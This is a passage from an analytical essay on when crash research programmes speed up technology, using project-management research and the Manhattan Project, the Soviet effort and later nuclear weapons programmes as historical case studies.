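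To save time, a manager also has to spend the money on the critical path, the longest chain of tasks that depend on each other. Suppose a factory takes three years to build while another team spends two years designing the product. Hiring more designers saves no time. Halving the construction time brings the finish forward by only one year, because the design then takes longest. Mirjalili, Barghi and Sikari (2025), in *Resource-Based Time and Cost Prediction in Project Networks*, caution that such simple plans go wrong when different chains need the same people or equipment, since a delay in one then spreads to the others.

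Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single AI agents with teams of agents across 260 set-ups, giving each team the same total computing budget as a single agent. On financial analysis, which has separable parts, the best kind of team did 80.8% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did worse, by between 39% and 70%. The experiment measured the quality of results, not speed. Because the budgets were equal, it isolates the harm from splitting up a serial task, and extra resources might partly offset that harm.

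Adding people can also slow down work that they could in principle share. Brooks's law, from Frederick Brooks's book *The Mythical Man-Month*, is that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers have to learn the work before they are useful, and experienced staff have to interrupt their own work to teach them.

Suppose ten people are working on a project and the manager hires ten more. For two months the newcomers produce nothing, and training them takes up half the original team's time. After that, all twenty work at full speed. If the original team had two months of work left, the project now takes two and a half months, but if it had twelve months left, the project takes seven and a half. In this example, hiring saves time only when the original team has more than three months of work left. Brooks's law is therefore a stronger argument against adding people near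 the end of a project than against a crash programme that lasts for years.

A larger team also has to spend more time on coordination, even after the newcomers have learned the job. Suppose everyone deals directly with everyone else, and each colleague takes up 1% of a person's time. Under the formula in *Avalon-M1*, a team of 10 does the work of 9.1 people who don't need to coordinate, a team of 50 does the work of 25.5, and a team of 75 does the work of only 19.5. If people deal only with their own manager and subordinates, coordination takes just 2% of the average person's time, however large the organisation is. A big programme therefore needs a hierarchy, but decisions that pass through several layers take longer.

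Data on real software teams point in the same direction overall, but the findings are mixed. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Gut and Goldman, 2024) re-examined two studies of open-source projects that had reached opposite conclusions. One found that output per person fell as teams grew, based on 58 projects with more than 50 contributors, while the other found that it rose in 104 of 164 mostly smaller projects. Gut and Goldman attributed the disagreement partly to project size and partly to the studies' statistical methods, which were biased in opposite directions. A later study by Gote and colleagues found slight gains from adding people to teams of fewer than 20, and losses in larger teams.

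*Oops!... I did it again* (2025), which revisits that later study, reports that Gote and colleagues concluded that Brooks's law applies to collaborative software development. But a fall in output per person doesn't by itself show that adding people slows a project down. If a team doubles in size and each member gets 30% less done, the team is less efficient but still gets 40% more done.

Replacing people with AI agents does not remove the problem of coordination. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of 1 to 32 agents build web applications. Each agent processed the least text in teams of about eight, and they attribute the rise in larger teams to coordination. But the amount of text measures neither speed nor quality, so this does not show that teams of eight finish soonest. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds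 that agents may worsen coordination between people, because a person with capable agents produces more, which leaves colleagues with more to check and fit together with their own work.

### Secrecy, early commitment and diverted staff

Crash programmes often work in secret, and security officers may stop teams from discussing their work with each other. The simplest problem this causes is duplicated work. Suppose two teams can each test five of ten candidate materials. They cover all ten if they divide the list between them, but only seven and a half on average if each chooses at random without knowing what the other is testing. A team may also repeat a failure that another team could have warned it about, or build on a mistake that an outsider would have caught. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, mistakes multiplied 17.2-fold when agents worked without checking each other, compared with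 4.4-fold when a coordinator reviewed their results.

Secrecy can slow progress outside the programme as well. Gross studied inventions that the US government ordered to be kept secret during the Second World War, and found that later patents were less likely to cite those that had stayed secret for a long time. Firms that received many secrecy orders, especially those outside the war research effort, moved their patenting into other fields, and some stopped patenting for a while. In terms of the illustrative model, secrecy can reduce background progress, which matters most if the programme fails or a later one has to build on what outsiders know. Patents are an imperfect measure, since a firm can continue research that it no longer patents.

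Choosing a design early is a gamble that can save time. Suppose that testing a design takes a year and building the plant takes three. A cautious manager tests first and finishes in four years. A manager in a hurry starts building at once and finishes in three if the design works. If tests show after a year that it doesn't, the programme has to start again with a better design. When switching is easy, the total is then four years, so the manager has wasted money but lost no time. If clearing away the first plant takes another year, the total is five years, and building early saves time on average only if the design has a better than even chance of working. If the fault shows up only when the finished plant fails, the total is at least six years, and the design needs a better than two-in-three chance.

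Overlapping the steps of a project also creates rework, because people build on results that later change. Pessoa, Naess and colleagues (2025), in *A Hybrid Agent-Based and System Dynamics Framework for Modelling Project Execution*, simulated an early-stage research project of 15 tasks. Doing the tasks in sequence instead of in parallel cut the time spent on rework by 88%. The project may not have finished sooner, because tasks in a sequence have to wait for each other, and the result depends on the simulation's assumptions.

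Finally, a programme takes people from other promising work. Money can buy equipment quickly, but it takes years to train a specialist, so in the short run a programme mostly hires people who are already working on something else. Suppose a field has 100 specialists and a programme recruits 60 of them. With better equipment, each recruit gets 50% more done. The programme then does the work of 90 people, and with the 40 who remain outside, the field's total output rises from 100 to 130. Somebody who looked only at the programme would greatly overestimate how much it had sped up the field. If the recruits spent their first year waiting for clearances and laboratories, the field would slow down for that year.

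Levin and Maas point out that a government racing for AGI might disrupt research in companies and universities outside the programme by changing its rules on immigration, intellectual property and exports.

### Signs that a problem is ready

Levin and Maas propose six signs that a problem's surface area has become large enough for a sprint:

- Researchers can list sub-problems that would together produce the technology.
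- They can estimate how much progress a given amount of money, data or equipment will bring.
- Progress depends more on things that money can buy than on rare discoveries.
- There are several ways around each likely obstacle.
- Tests give results quickly.
- Laboratories and governments behave as if they know how to use much larger sums.

The authors call these signs rough and ask for further research. They have not tested the signs systematically against past programmes, including ones that failed.

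Measurable progress and quick tests are probably the most useful signs, because a government can check for them cheaply. It can double the budget of one part of the work for a year and see whether results come faster. A list of sub-problems is less reliable because it contains only the steps people already know about; a physicist in 1932 could not have listed fission, which was discovered in 1938.

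Government behaviour is even weaker evidence. A state may start a programme out of fear of a rival, even if it doubts that the science is ready. Governments also make honest mistakes, as the US defence research agency DARPA did when it launched its Strategic Computing programme in 1983.

Formal scales still require judgement. NASA's technology readiness levels run from basic principles to a fully operational system, and many industries now use them. Pessoa and colleagues cite interviews in which researchers and managers valued the scale as a common language but found the assessments subjective and the definitions ambiguous.

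In the AI agent experiments, Kim and colleagues could pick the best way to organise the agents in 87% of new cases, using measured features of the tasks and teams. But their model explained only about 37% of the variation in how well the agents did. It was much easier to predict which way of dividing the work would be best than how much it would help, even with hundreds of controlled trials, which a government deciding on a crash programme does not have.

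The signs are therefore better at ruling out a sprint than at guaranteeing one. A crash programme is very likely premature if leading researchers cannot say what they would do with ten times the money. Even if they can, the programme may still run into an unforeseen step.

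## Did the Manhattan Project bring the atomic bomb forward?

The Manhattan Project almost certainly brought the atomic bomb forward, probably by four years or more. A bomb needed enormous industrial plants that no company or university had a reason to build, so without the project there would have been no bomb until some government paid for them. If the United States had started earlier, it would probably have had a bomb sooner, though starting a year earlier would have saved less than a year.

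### From fission to a full commitment

In fission, a neutron splits the nucleus of an atom and releases energy. The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered it in uranium in Berlin in December 1938. Enrico Fermi's team had produced fission in 1934 but mistook the products for new, heavier elements, and nobody proved otherwise for four years. Ord recounts that Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer then realised independently, within only about a week, that the neutrons from one fission might cause others in a chain reaction. In April 1939 Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published measurements showing that fission released enough neutrons for this.

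The first requests for government money were small. According to Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official 1945 account, they came mainly from a few foreign-born physicists around Leo Szilard, because American-born physicists were not used to thinking of their science as a source of weapons. In July 1939, according to the US Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, Szilard wanted perhaps 50 tons of graphite and 5 tons of uranium for work on a chain reaction, at a cost of about $35,000. The Army and Navy refused. Szilard then helped Albert Einstein write to President Roosevelt, who heard about the letter on 11 October and set up a committee on uranium.

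The committee Roosevelt set up after Einstein's letter moved slowly, and many scientists thought the government should go faster. Private foundations paid for most of the research in 1939 and 1940. By early 1941 the committee had concluded that a bomb was possible in theory but unlikely to come soon (Wellerstein 2014, *A bomb without Einstein?*). Wellerstein thinks the letter mattered much less than its fame suggests, because Roosevelt might have set up a similar committee anyway, and a bomb project could have followed even without a committee.

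The push came from Britain, where the MAUD Committee reported in July 1941 that a bomb could be built in time to affect the war. Lyman Briggs, who led the committee's American counterpart, filed the report away without showing it to the scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist on the British project, flew over to find out why nobody had replied, and took the news to Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley. Oliphant's message also reached Vannevar Bush, who was in charge of the government's war research, and on 9 October 1941 Roosevelt approved a larger effort. The physicist Cameron Reed writes in *Centrifugation and the Manhattan Project* that the chemist James Conant, one of the effort's leaders, decided in May 1942 to pursue all the methods at a planned cost of $80 million. Full commitment followed in September.

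Ord's spending figures show how sharp the change was.

| Period | Government spending | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| January to October 1939 | Almost nothing | – |
| October 1939 to September 1942 | $15 million | $0.4 million |
| September 1942 to August 1945 | $1.8 billion | About $50 million |

Fermi's team achieved the first chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942. The project tested a plutonium bomb on 16 July 1945, and American aircraft bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki on 6 and 9 August.

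### How the project bought time

Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope (variety of the element) that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical and only slightly heavier, so separating the two (enrichment) takes a great deal of equipment. A bomb can instead use plutonium, which forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a reactor. Chemists can extract plutonium much more easily because it is a different element from uranium.

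In 1942 nobody knew which route would work, and the project paid for several. The shares of total cost in the table come from Ord.

| Route | How it works | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | Pumps push uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter isotope passes slightly faster | 26% |
| Electromagnetic separation | Magnets bend a beam of uranium, and the lighter isotope bends more | 24% |
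| Thermal diffusion | The lighter isotope drifts towards the hot side of a column | 1% |
| Centrifuge | A spinning tube throws the heavier isotope outwards | Dropped before a full-scale plant |
| Plutonium production at Hanford | Reactors turn uranium-238 into plutonium | 20% |

Managers ended up running the enrichment plants in series, feeding the output of one into the next. Thermal diffusion could not reach weapons grade, but it was an efficient first stage. Ord says the project's leaders realised this very late in the war. However, Reed's slides include a decision from early 1943 to enrich uranium to 36.6% by diffusion and finish enriching it in the electromagnetic plant, so at least part of the idea was older.

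The project also developed two types of bomb. The uranium bomb was a gun that fired one piece of uranium into another. The gun was too slow for plutonium, because an unavoidable impurity, plutonium-240, would set off the reaction before the pieces came together. The plutonium bomb therefore used implosion, in which explosives squeeze the metal from all sides. Luckily, the scientists had already considered implosion when they discovered the problem. Ord suspects that if they had known about it sooner, they might have given up on plutonium.

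In hindsight, the project could probably have abandoned either bomb and lost little time. The plutonium bomb worked on 16 July and the uranium bomb three weeks later. Ord estimates that the uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route, so most of the money went on the bomb that came second. But if the government had chosen only one route in 1942 and that route had failed, it would have had to start again in the middle of the war.

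Managers saved more time by building plants before engineers had settled the designs. The Department of Energy's *Centrifuges* records that on 12 November 1942 the committee overseeing the project approved going straight to full-scale diffusion and electromagnetic plants. Nobody yet had a suitable barrier for the diffusion plant, and developing one took until 1944, as the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford points out in an interview for Scientific American's *An Alternate History of the Atomic Age*. If builders had waited for the barrier, the plant would probably not have been running until 1946.

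The Manhattan Project could buy labour much more easily than scientific talent. Construction took two-thirds of the working time. Conditions were bad and many people left, so about 500,000 people worked on the project in total, roughly four times its peak workforce. Theoretical and practical scientific work made up only 8% of the cost, but the United States had few elite scientists to spare, and they were also needed for radar and other war projects. The country had as many as it did partly because it had a large network of well-funded universities, and partly because Hitler had forced many Jewish scientists out of Europe.

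### Would an earlier start have meant an earlier bomb?

The project took 34 months to test a bomb, counting from September 1942. James Mangi imagines an earlier start but keeps the duration at about three years. On that reasoning, a project started in September 1941 would have tested a bomb in July 1944, ten months before Germany surrendered.

This doesn't account for an earlier project starting with less knowledge. How much longer it would have taken depends on which knowledge was missing and why.

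| Knowledge | When American scientists had it | Would a crash programme have found it sooner? |
|---|---|---|
| An efficient layout for a reactor | July 1939 | Hardly, since Fermi and Szilard needed only a few months |
| Uranium-235 is the isotope that fissions with slow neutrons | March 1940 | Perhaps by some months |
| Plutonium should work in a bomb | May 1940 in theory, 1941 by experiment | Perhaps by some months |
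| A fairly small amount of uranium-235 would explode | 1941, from Britain | Probably by a year or more |
| A reactor can sustain a chain reaction | December 1942 | Probably by a year or more |

The fourth item was the most important. Critical mass is the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction, and a bomb is practical only if that amount is small. Uranium absorbs slow neutrons more readily than fast ones, but a bomb that relied on slow neutrons would blow itself apart before much of the uranium had reacted. According to Ord, the American programme went two years without considering a uranium-235 bomb that used fast neutrons, until the British explained the idea. The official history, available on Atomic Archive, says instead that physicists knew by March 1940 that a bomb would need fast neutrons.

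Both accounts can be right if the Americans knew that a bomb using slow neutrons would fail but did not know whether one using fast neutrons would work. They had no enriched uranium to test. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Britain, instead estimated the critical mass on paper and warned the British government that it might be small. The calculation needed almost no money. In a larger American project, somebody would probably have made the same estimate, and somebody would almost certainly have read the British one.

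Plutonium would have been a serious gap in knowledge only for a project that started before 1941. American scientists worked out in May 1940 that it should be suitable for a bomb. Glenn Seaborg's team isolated it in early 1941 and showed by experiment that it fissions much as uranium-235 does. The team worked at one of the world's best-equipped laboratories, so extra money might have saved it some months but probably not a year.

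The reactor is the clearest case of a lack of money delaying the work. Szilard's 5 tons of uranium would not have been enough for a working reactor, since Ord estimates that a graphite one needed about 50 tonnes. But $35,000 in 1939 would have paid for useful measurements and helped suppliers learn how pure the graphite had to be. British and German scientists both underrated graphite, perhaps because their samples were impure, and gave up on it. The actual crash programme started before anybody had a working reactor, so an earlier programme could have done the same.

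The next table shows how much the answer depends on the time the missing research would add. In the first column, the research adds nothing to the project's 34 months, as in Mangi's counterfactual. In the second, a crash programme does each missing year of research in six months. In the third, money does not speed up the research.

| Start date | No extra time | Six extra months per year | Twelve extra months per year |
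|---|---|---|---|
| September 1942 | July 1945 | July 1945 | July 1945 |
| September 1941 | July 1944 | January 1945 | July 1945 |
| September 1940 | July 1943 | July 1944 | July 1945 |
| September 1939 | July 1942 | January 1944 | July 1945 |

The third column is too pessimistic because some of the delay had nothing to do with physics. The MAUD report sat in a file, and researchers lacked graphite that cost less than a bomber. The first column is too optimistic because an early project would have had to acquire knowledge that the actual project had from the start. A project begun in September 1941, when plutonium had been discovered and the British findings were available, would probably have led to a test between July 1944 and January 1945. The range is much wider for starts in 1939 and 1940 because more of the missing knowledge depended on a few people having the right idea.

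Wellerstein's account of the politics fits this. The committee was pessimistic until the British arrived with a better estimate. Wellerstein thinks the United States would probably not have had a bomb by the summer of 1945 if things had stayed as they were in early 1941, so the arrival date depended heavily on when officials became convinced.

An early project might also have backed the wrong methods. The British MAUD Committee called for gaseous diffusion and, as Atomic Archive notes, dismissed plutonium, electromagnetic separation and the centrifuge. American scientists preferred the centrifuge. *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012) reports that it was allocated nearly four times as much money as diffusion in 1941. A government that adopted the British plan in the summer of 1941 would have left out plutonium, which produced the first explosion. To avoid this, it would have had to pay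 for several methods from the start. That might have been difficult before the United States entered the war in December 1941, because a secret project would have had a weaker claim on steel and labour.

### Did dropping the centrifuge cost a year?

A different technical choice, as well as an earlier start, might have produced an earlier bomb. Benford argues that Groves lost about a year in 1942 by choosing gaseous diffusion over the centrifuge. He heard this from the physicist Edward Teller, who put the cost of the mistake at more than half a billion dollars. Benford thinks another six months of work would have solved the centrifuge's problems, and that the United States would then have had a bomb in the spring of 1944. He is not a neutral judge. The hero of his novel on this premise is his father-in-law, Karl Cohen, who worked out much of the theory of the wartime centrifuge.

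The technical part of the argument has better support. Wartime centrifuges shook badly at certain speeds and wore out their bearings. In the early 1950s Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist held prisoner in the Soviet Union, and his colleagues solved these problems with three fairly simple changes. They stood the rotor on the tip of a needle, which nearly eliminated friction. They used loose bearings, which let the rotor balance itself, and drove it with electromagnetic fields, like the armature of a motor. According to Wellerstein, R. Scott Kemp, a specialist in nuclear proliferation, concluded that engineers could have made these changes before the Manhattan Project. In an earlier article, *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development*, Kemp (2009) writes that Zippe came to the University of Virginia in August 1958 and built a working copy of the Soviet machine in less than a year.

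The Manhattan Project concentrated its centrifuge work on one man, Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia. Wellerstein notes that although the project tried every method, it usually gave each one to a single laboratory or leader. This meant that no rival team was working on a better centrifuge if Beams's design was poor. Ord similarly thinks the American team committed too quickly to a basic design and then only adjusted it.

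The wartime centrifuge was not a complete failure either. In May 1942 Conant's plan set aside $38 million, nearly half the total, for a centrifuge plant. By the autumn, Beams's machine was separating only 60% as much as theory predicted, and motors, shafts and bearings kept failing in the full-scale model built by Westinghouse. The November decisions left the centrifuge with limited research money. Even so, a smaller machine ran for 93 days from August 1943 before an oil leak wrecked it in December. Reed found in Army records that the pilot machines came close to the predicted enrichment. According to one document from December 1943, the centrifuge plant was even far ahead of the diffusion plant.

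However, enriching enough uranium for a bomb would have taken thousands of these machines. The chemist Harold Urey, who led the work at Columbia University, first estimated that a plant producing 100 grams of uranium-235 a day would need 6,000. After Beams's poor results, the estimate rose to as many as 25,000. In December 1943 it was 30,000 for 400 grams a day, or 7,500 per 100 grams. Westinghouse had offered to deliver 1,000 machines a month, starting six months after an order.

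These figures allow a rough test of Benford's claim, assuming the government had ordered centrifuges in November 1942 and each one had begun working at full output on delivery. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 50 kilograms of uranium-235.

| Machines needed for 100 grams a day | Enough uranium for one bomb |
|---|---|
| 6,000 (Urey's first estimate) | July 1944 |
| 7,500 (December 1943 estimate) | September 1944 |
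| 25,000 (autumn 1942 estimate) | October 1945 |

The first row shows a gain of almost a year, but only if Westinghouse could have mass-produced a machine that was still breaking down. If the company had first taken Benford's six months to fix the design, the first two dates would have been January and March 1945, only about four to six months before the actual test. Even those dates are optimistic, because the first few thousand centrifuges would have produced no weapons-grade uranium until engineers had connected and balanced them in a long chain, with each one enriching the gas a little more.

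Zippe's improvements would not have reduced the number of centrifuges needed. Waters (2003), in *The American Gas Centrifuge*, gives the machines' output in separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. The larger wartime machine weighed 3,200 pounds, ran on a steam turbine and produced one unit a year. Zippe's was 13 inches long and used less than 10 watts, but it produced 0.45 units a year. By the standard formula, the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb took roughly 11,000 units, so making it in a year would have required about 24,000 of Zippe's machines. They would have been far easier to build and power than Beams's, but the project would still have needed a new industry to make them.

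Six months would probably also have been too short to find the improvements. Groups in several countries worked on the friction problem after the war, but the solution took until the early 1950s. These groups had much less money than the Manhattan Project, but they needed a different basic design, which more money does not reliably produce.

Groves was probably right to end the centrifuge work in January 1944. Officials then expected a centrifuge plant to reach 400 grams a day in December 1945 and a kilogram a day in September 1946. The decision of November 1942 is easier to criticise, since a second centrifuge team would have cost little compared with the diffusion plant. With luck, the team might have saved some months, but saving a full year would have required almost everything to go right.

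### When would the bomb have come without the programme?

In *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on arms races that rested on mistakes, Haydn Belfield considers it plausible that the Manhattan Project brought nuclear weapons forward "by perhaps a decade". Belfield argues mostly from politics. Scientists pressed for the bomb because they feared a German one, and the government would probably not have made such an effort without their pressure. After the war, it would have been harder to justify spending so much on an unproven weapon. Belfield adds that the Soviet Union needed a great deal of espionage to catch up by 1949. The essay does not estimate how long the engineering would have taken in peacetime.

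Other writers are more cautious about dates. Wellerstein says only that a bomb by the summer of 1945 was unlikely without the change of course in 1941. *The tragedy of the Manhattan Project*, a commentator's essay on nuclear power, imagines that Hitler never came to power. In that scenario, no government puts large sums into fission in 1939, and scientists build a series of research reactors over several years. The author thinks military uses would have followed from civilian ones but does not say when. The essay's scenario removes the whole war, while Wellerstein's removes only the American decision to take the bomb seriously, so the two would lead to different dates.

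Ordinary research would not have produced a bomb on its own. The uranium committee was spending about $5 million a year, and at that rate it would have taken 360 years to spend the $1.8 billion that the Manhattan Project spent. The realistic alternative to the Manhattan Project is therefore a later project, in the United States or elsewhere.

If a government had started a bomb project in 1946 and taken three to five years, the bomb would have arrived between 1949 and 1951, four to six years later than it did. Belfield's figure of a decade would be right only if a project of the same length had started between 1950 and 1952. The answer depends much more on when a government would have committed to a project than on how long the work would have taken.

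There are good reasons to expect that, without the Manhattan Project, a bomb programme would have started soon after the war. The basic science was public, and all five major powers in the war had looked into a bomb. The discoveries did not depend on one person. In a letter that Wellerstein quotes, Lawrence wrote that Philip Abelson, a scientist at Berkeley, had been about to discover fission, and that the Americans would have found it within weeks if the Germans had kept it secret. Rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union would also have given both a motive to try to build a bomb.

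On the other hand, without an American bomb, governments would have known much less about whether one was possible. Ord considers its feasibility one of the most important secrets of the war, because officials could not tell whether the job would take years or decades, and might have spent a fortune for nothing. Hiroshima removed this doubt, and the Soviet government immediately enlarged its programme. Otherwise, some government would have had to take the risk first, and in peacetime it could have put off the decision for years.

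A delay of four to ten years is therefore a reasonable estimate, and the lower half of that range seems more likely. British scientists had already made a convincing case for the bomb by 1941, and any government that felt threatened after the war could have acted on it. A later project would also have had research reactors to build on, so it might have needed less time or money than the Manhattan Project. But it might not have had a good centrifuge, because Zippe developed his while working for the Soviet uranium-enrichment programme.

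## How long did other countries' nuclear weapons projects take, and why?

Outside the United States, the projects that produced a nuclear weapon took between four and 29 years. On average, those that began after 1970 took more than twice as long as earlier ones, although far more of the science was public by then. This seems to contradict the argument that later projects are shorter because they have more to build on. Most of the states that started later were probably less able to use the science, and many had to work in secret or risk attack.

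### Five countries and one wartime crash programme

All five major powers looked into building a bomb during the Second World War, but only the United States started a crash programme before the war ended. The figures in the table come from Ord and from the Atomic Heritage Foundation's interview with the historian David Holloway, *David Holloway's Interview* (2018).

| Country | Government work began | Largest wartime effort | Result |
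|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1939 | About 125,000 people | First test in July 1945 |
| Germany | 1939 | About 1,000 people | No bomb design and no working reactor |
| Britain | 1940 | A research project, which then joined the American one | First test of its own in 1952 |
| Japan | 1941 | About 100 researchers | No bomb |
| Soviet Union | 1939, restarted in 1942 | About 1,000 people or fewer in early 1945 | First test in August 1949 |

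Britain decided in 1941 to build a bomb, but its scientists had badly underestimated the cost. The MAUD report estimated that a plant able to make ten uranium bombs a year would cost $20 million. The American plants cost more than 40 times as much. Japan was short of both uranium and staff.

Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) used the Manhattan Project's costs, staffing and timing to judge what Germany could have done. In *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*, they conclude that Germany could have had a few plutonium bombs in 1944 only if it had begun an aggressive, well-coordinated project by about mid-1940, and that even then success was very unlikely.

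Germany lacked the money and electricity to build a uranium bomb. The American uranium enrichment plants at Oak Ridge cost about $1.2 billion, while Germany's whole V-2 rocket programme cost 2 billion marks, or about $800 million at the 1940 exchange rate. By the end of the war Oak Ridge was using nearly 1% of American electricity, and Germany generated less than a third as much electricity as the United States. The plutonium works at Hanford cost much less than Oak Ridge, about $390 million.

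Germany had only about four years to develop plutonium bombs. Its scientists learned from an American article in June 1940 that a reactor would produce plutonium, and the bombs had to be ready by about the Allied invasion in June 1944. If the industrial work had taken three years, as it did in the United States, only one year would have remained for basic research, which took the Allies about three. Popp and colleagues think a well-funded programme could have done this research much faster. On this timetable, the German project would have started two years before the Manhattan Project, taken a year longer and finished a year earlier.

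Germany also lacked equipment and materials that American scientists had. In 1939 the United States had nine cyclotrons, the particle accelerators that could make small samples of plutonium for study, and Germany had none in operation. Germany produced less than 14 tonnes of uranium metal during the whole war, while a single American pilot reactor held about 100 tonnes. German graphite also contained more impurities than American graphite. According to Popp and colleagues, the physicist Walther Bothe correctly measured how well German graphite would work in a reactor, although many historians thought he had made a mistake. Germany therefore had a good reason to choose heavy water, even though it was scarce.

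Germany had no bomb mainly because it never started a bomb programme, not because of these shortages. In the summer of 1940 it had just defeated France and saw no need for one. None of its physicists worked out how a bomb would function or how much material it would take, so officials had no basis for a decision. The historian Mark Walker argues that the scientists worked as hard as they could with the resources they had. Popp and colleagues disagree, because an official review of the project in February 1942 praised plutonium as an explosive but described no work on it.

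### What did espionage save the Soviet Union?

Stalin ordered a study of the uranium bomb on 28 September 1942, the same month Groves took over the Manhattan Project. But the Soviet project grew slowly, because a country fighting for survival had few people to spare. In May 1945 the project's leaders were asking for only another 400. Stalin turned it into a crash programme on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were involved, about half of them in uranium prospecting or mining.

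The Soviet project took nearly seven years from Stalin's 1942 order, but only four from full commitment. During those four years it had a great deal of stolen information to work with.

| Problem | What spies supplied | What the Soviet Union still had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a bomb was possible | The findings of the British MAUD report, in autumn 1941 | Decide whether to believe them |
| How to build a reactor | News in 1943 that natural uranium would work | Find the uranium and build the reactor |
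| Plutonium | Its use in a bomb, and later its tendency to fission spontaneously | Produce it in large reactors |
| Enriched uranium | Summaries of American research | Build plants, which produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951 |
| Bomb design | A detailed description of the American plutonium bomb | Make and test a version of it |

The spies' information was useful only because Soviet physicists could understand and check it. In 1941, before the German invasion stopped their work, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton had calculated that a bomb would need only about 10 kilograms of uranium-235. Holloway thinks Soviet scientists could have built a bomb without the spies, though more slowly. Officials also had to trust the information. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected that the MAUD report was a trap, and at first nobody acted on it.

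Holloway thinks espionage cut "months or even years" from the Soviet project (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 1995). Ord reports that the usual estimate is one to two years. The two-year figure comes from the writer Richard Rhodes and rests mainly on the Soviet Union learning about plutonium in March 1943. Without spies, it would have had to wait until the Americans published their official account in August 1945.

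Two years may be too high an estimate of the time saved. Knowing about plutonium 29 months early saved two years only if scientists could make good use of that time, but until the end of the war Kurchatov's laboratory had few people and very little uranium. Having the bomb design may also have saved less time than it seems. The Soviet Union could not test a bomb until it had the plutonium, and a fault closed its first production reactor for a year. Having the design early brought the test forward only if designing a bomb from scratch would have taken longer than producing the plutonium.

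The Soviet project was short of uranium, which espionage could not supply. In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get enough. Its officers had found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, said this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. The lower estimate of the time saved by espionage is also a year. In 1946 prospectors found large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany, and most of the early project's uranium came from Eastern Europe.

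Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb in 1947, but even with all this help the project finished about two years late. If espionage saved one to two years, the project would have taken five or six years without it, about as long as the later British and French projects.

### Seventeen projects since 1942

The fullest comparison of these projects is *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, by the political scientist Jacques Hymans. It covers 17 states that decided at the highest level to build a bomb, and leaves out those that only explored the idea. Hymans counts each project from that decision until the state first tests a bomb, has usable weapons without a test (as in a few cases), or abandons the goal, which counts as failure.

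| Start | Country | Years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | United States | 3 | Success |
| 1945 | Soviet Union | 4 | Success |
| 1946 | Britain | 6 | Success |
| 1954 | France | 6 | Success |
| 1955 | China | 9 | Success |
| 1958 | Israel | 15 | Success |
| 1964 | India | 10 | Success |
| 1970 | Libya | 33 | Abandoned |
| 1970 | South Korea | 8 | Abandoned |
| 1972 | Pakistan | 18 | Success |
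| 1974 | South Africa | 5 | Success |
| 1974 | Yugoslavia | 13 | Abandoned |
| 1978 | Brazil | 12 | Abandoned |
| 1980 | North Korea | 29 | Success |
| 1982 | Iraq | 9 | Abandoned |
| 1985 | Iran | 26 by 2011 | Undecided |
| 2001 | Syria | 6 | Abandoned |

All seven projects that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten later projects succeeded, and those three took about 17 years on average.

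Hymans warns that all such lists are unreliable, because states hide their nuclear work and scholars disagree about how to date it. For example, *Exporting the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2010) reports a widespread belief that Israel had built its first weapon by 1967, which would make its project nine years long instead of 15. A Carnegie Endowment review of Hymans's book (2013) gives China about five years instead of nine. Both changes would shorten the early projects and widen the gap between them and the later ones. Counting North Korea's failed 2006 test as the end of its project would make that project three years shorter, but the average for later successes would still be over 16 years.

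The small number of cases is a bigger problem. The later average depends on three projects, and South Africa's was quicker than Britain's. The fall in the success rate is more striking, but a state that abandoned its project may have been able to finish it. An Israeli air strike destroyed Syria's suspected reactor in 2007, and the Gulf War of 1991 ended most of Iraq's work.

Projects were already getting longer before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, came into force in 1970. The first four projects took three to six years, and the next three took nine to 15.

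The projects also differed greatly in scale. Hymans dates each one from a political decision, whether or not it came with exceptional funding. The Soviet project was a crash programme by any definition, but a state could be on his list for years with a modest budget.

### Why did the later projects take longer?

In the illustrative model, a later project is shorter because others have already done some of the work, but this holds only if both projects work at the same speed. A later project with half as much left to do, working at a quarter of the speed, takes twice as long. The later nuclear projects must therefore have worked much more slowly, or others must have done less of the work for them than the published science suggests.

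Hymans blames political leaders who interfered with their scientists. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013), he argues that the early projects went well because scientists and engineers controlled their own work and could base decisions on evidence. Most later projects were in developing countries where one powerful leader faced few institutional limits. Such leaders tend to overrule experts and promote loyalists, and the more they want the bomb, the more they interfere.

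Hymans's main example of failure is Iraq, which spent about a billion dollars over nearly a decade and produced no highly enriched uranium. Its engineers lost their initial enthusiasm as the leadership distrusted them and set them against each other. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq tried to make a single bomb within months from reactor fuel that France and Russia had supplied. Hymans reports that this crash programme made almost no progress either.

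China succeeded despite having a similar kind of government. Hymans credits General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project and protected its experts from politics. China tested a bomb in 1964, three years ahead of its target. If the test had come on schedule, the Cultural Revolution, which began in 1966, would probably have disrupted the project for a decade, as it did China's nuclear submarine programme.

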